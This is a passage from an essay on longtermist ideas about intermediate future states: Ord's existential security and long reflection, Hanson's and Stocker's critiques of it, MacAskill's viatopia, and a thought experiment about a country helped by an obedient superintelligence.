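MacAskill's footnotes list Nozick's framework as one possible way station towards something better, alongside Scott Alexander's similar "Archipelago" and MacAskill's own "morally exploratory world". In MacAskill's version, free choice leads to the best societies winning out over time. This makes it a way of searching for a destination, unlike Nozick's framework, because Nozick thought different people needed different societies. Jezos and bayeslord also like the idea of many small states competing for members and capital. But the states that win such a contest are the ones that attract and keep people or money,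 and they could do that with low taxes.

### Safety first, then a long reflection

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed an intermediate state in *The Precipice* (2020). He thinks humanity should first reach existential security, then go through a period he calls the long reflection, and only then try to achieve its potential.

An existential risk, in his sense, threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential through extinction, a collapse with no recovery or a permanent dystopia. *What is existential security* quotes his description of security as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". A steady low risk may not be enough, since at 1% per century civilisation would last only 100 centuries on average. If the risk instead fell by a tenth every century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be just over 90%.

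A shrinking risk also has to shrink fast enough for the total risk to stay small. If the risk were 1% in the first century, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on, it would keep falling forever, but a catastrophe would still be certain eventually. In practice that might not matter, because the chance of surviving the first million centuries would be about 87%. *What is existential security* points out that a constant risk could also be acceptable if it were tiny. At 1 in 100 trillion per year, the total risk over a trillion years is about 1%.

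Existential security therefore has the same requirement as a government that rules for a billion years: the yearly risk of failure must either keep shrinking or be tiny from the start. Steadily reducing the risk of catastrophe might also make rulers increasingly hard to remove.

During the long reflection, people would work out what kind of future is best before doing anything irreversible about it. In 2018 interviews collected in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill imagined perhaps 10 billion people debating these questions for 10,000 years, and on another occasion suggested a million years. He thought this would be a small delay for a species that might last billions of years. If it lasts one billion, 10,000 years is like seven hours in an 80-year life.

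Ord's version is milder. He guesses that the period would last centuries or more, and compares it to the Renaissance, when ordinary life and most kinds of progress went on as usual. People could act before finishing the inquiry, as long as they were confident enough about the broad shape of their aim before each step that could lock in a large part of the future. His plan only postpones the choice of a destination, since he writes that the ultimate purpose is "a final answer" to the question of which future is best.

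### Whether the reflection would ever end

Robin Hanson thinks the plan for a long reflection is dangerous. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson (2021) argues that irreversible change is normal. Many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that nobody could practically undo, as happened with the spread of the car. Preventing such changes for centuries would require something much more intrusive than a nuclear weapons treaty, and Hanson says it would deserve to be called a world government.

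His second worry is that after centuries of discussion in a static world, people might come to think that a static world was right. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep blocking it, and the pause could last forever.

The year before, MichaelA had told a different critic that the reflection would rule out only actions that might turn out to be major, irreversible mistakes. People could still do minor things, or things they were already confident about. This answers the objection that everything would stop, but not Hanson's point that minor actions add up to something major when millions of people take them.

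Some replies in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* accept that Hanson might be right but say that an endless reflection would still be better than extinction or a future in which economic pressure had removed everything people now value. That may be so, but the reflection would then be the lesser of several evils and no longer a route to the best future.

Ord suggests that some irreversible choices, such as deliberately causing human extinction, might require a large supermajority. That seems sensible for extinction, but if ending the reflection required a three-quarters majority, just over a quarter of the population could prolong it indefinitely. A sunset clause would reverse the default by ending the reflection on a fixed date unless a supermajority voted to renew it. People might then have to act before they were ready, but a minority couldn't prolong the reflection against everyone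 else's wishes.

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Felix Stocker doubts that the reflection could begin. He argues that people can't remove the risk of nuclear war without changing who governs the world, which is the sort of decision the reflection is meant to examine. The same goes for enhancing human intelligence or extending lives so that people would see the results. He also expects someone to break the pause, because the first group to settle the galaxy would gain so much. He asks what the 500 generations who lived through the reflection would get from it, quoting the Russian radical Alexander Herzen: "A goal which is infinitely remote is no goal, only a deception". Ord's Renaissance is less open to this last objection than MacAskill's 10,000 years of debate, since people in the Renaissance had lives and ambitions of their own.

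A much shorter reflection would avoid several of these problems. MacAskill now says it might not take long in calendar time, since superintelligence could do so much of the thinking. Stocker uses an estimate that all the humans who ever lived performed about 10^36 mental operations, which a planet-sized computer could match in a millionth of a second. He still has doubts, because somebody has to build the computer first and philosophy may not be a calculation that more computing power improves. On LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, steven0461 makes the related argument that an AI able to shield humanity's thinking from harmful influences without blocking helpful ones would already need to understand human values well enough to work out much of the answer.

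In 2018 MacAskill thought it would be reckless to tell obedient AIs to find out what was right and then do it. He wanted them to offer arguments and leave the judgement to people, at least at first. If people have to judge the arguments, the computer's speed matters less than how quickly they can change their minds.

Stocker's last objection, which does not concern speed, is that people might not want to leave the reflection, whereas Hanson feared that they would be unable to. If humanity really could carry out a great philosophical project together, Stocker asks, "why would we ever want to stop?" Thinking about how to live is open-ended, so the intermediate state could become a perfectly good final one.

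### Viatopia

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he had "no clue" what a good society shared by humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. In 2025 he and Fin Moorhouse had argued in *No Easy Eutopia* that the very best futures are a narrow target that people could easily miss. He proposes viatopia as a way to aim for such a future without knowing what it would look like.

He defines it as a stage on society's way to a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. People lost in the wilderness may not know where to go, but they can tell that climbing higher will help them find out. The long reflection is one possible viatopia, and there might be others.

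Some of his provisional conditions are things a society would want whatever its aim, such as abundance, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk and the ability to trade and avoid wars. The others help it choose its direction. It should keep many futures open, encourage people to reflect on their values, let better arguments win and be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. Keeping futures open is in tension with making arrangements hard to overturn, as Ord also noticed when discussing whether to lock in a rule against lock-in.

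In Forethought's newsletter version, a society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. "Best feasible" means at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today.

This test is looser than the description. A society with a 50% chance of the best outcome and a 50% chance of painless extinction would pass, although it fails the condition about catastrophic risk. So would a society certain to spend eternity in a state half as good as the best, although that would be an end state rather than a way station. For people who don't think values can be added up like this, MacAskill suggests requiring a very high chance of a near-best future and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one, which fits the wilderness comparison better.

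A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* asked how aiming for viatopia would lead to different actions than aiming for protopia, since ordinary reformers also want wealth, peace and safety. The clearest difference is probably over whether to delay a benefit to keep more options open. A protopian has little reason to do so, but such delay may be central to a viatopia.

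The same commenter proposed that well-regulated markets might already be a viatopia. Another answered that even a perfect market guarantees only that nobody can gain without somebody else losing, which could still leave one person with a wonderful life and eight billion in misery. To reach a good outcome, a government may first have to redistribute a great deal, which requires deciding who should get what.

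A reader of the newsletter suggested "a Viatopia 'all the way down'", in which society keeps its options open and never settles on a final answer. MacAskill's way station would then lead to no final state, and would closely resemble More's perpetual progress.

### One society with superintelligent help

Suppose a country gains the help of an obedient superintelligence. The superintelligence immediately offers a treatment that stops ageing and a fleet of self-copying probes that could start claiming every star system within reach.

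People who aim at a direction would disagree among themselves. Popper's reformer would try the treatment in a few hospitals, fix what went wrong and then offer it more widely. The probes have no small, reversible version, so the reformer would probably not launch them. An accelerationist would launch them immediately, because most of the universe's free energy lies elsewhere. Max More wants people to live longer and move into space, but he also advises being "radical in intent but cautious in approach", which could support either decision.

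Under Nozick's rules, anyone who wanted the treatment could buy it, and a community of people who preferred to grow old could forbid it among themselves. Deciding who gets the stars is harder, because nobody owns them yet and whoever launched first might get them all. Nozick allowed people to claim unowned things only if this left nobody else worse off, which would be difficult to show for a galaxy. As a simple alternative, MacAskill once suggested giving each of 10 billion people an equal share of the universe, perhaps a thousand galaxies, and letting them trade.

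Ord would probably have preferred the country to reach this position later. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from July 2026, he favours preparations that include a moratorium on superintelligence and a verifiable deal between the United States and China. Given that the machine exists, he and MacAskill would first ask it to lower the risk of war, plagues and further dangerous AI, and the probes would wait. The treatment looks good on most moral views, but by Stocker's argument it should wait too, since it would change who is alive to take part in the debate and for how long.

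Suppose that ten years have passed, everyone is healthy and the worst risks are under control. Popper's reformers would look for the next most serious evil, which would be harder to find each year. Nozick's communities would each decide what to do, while the minimal state continued to protect people's right to leave them. Ord's society would still have a fleet of probes in storage and would need to settle how many people had to agree before it launched them.
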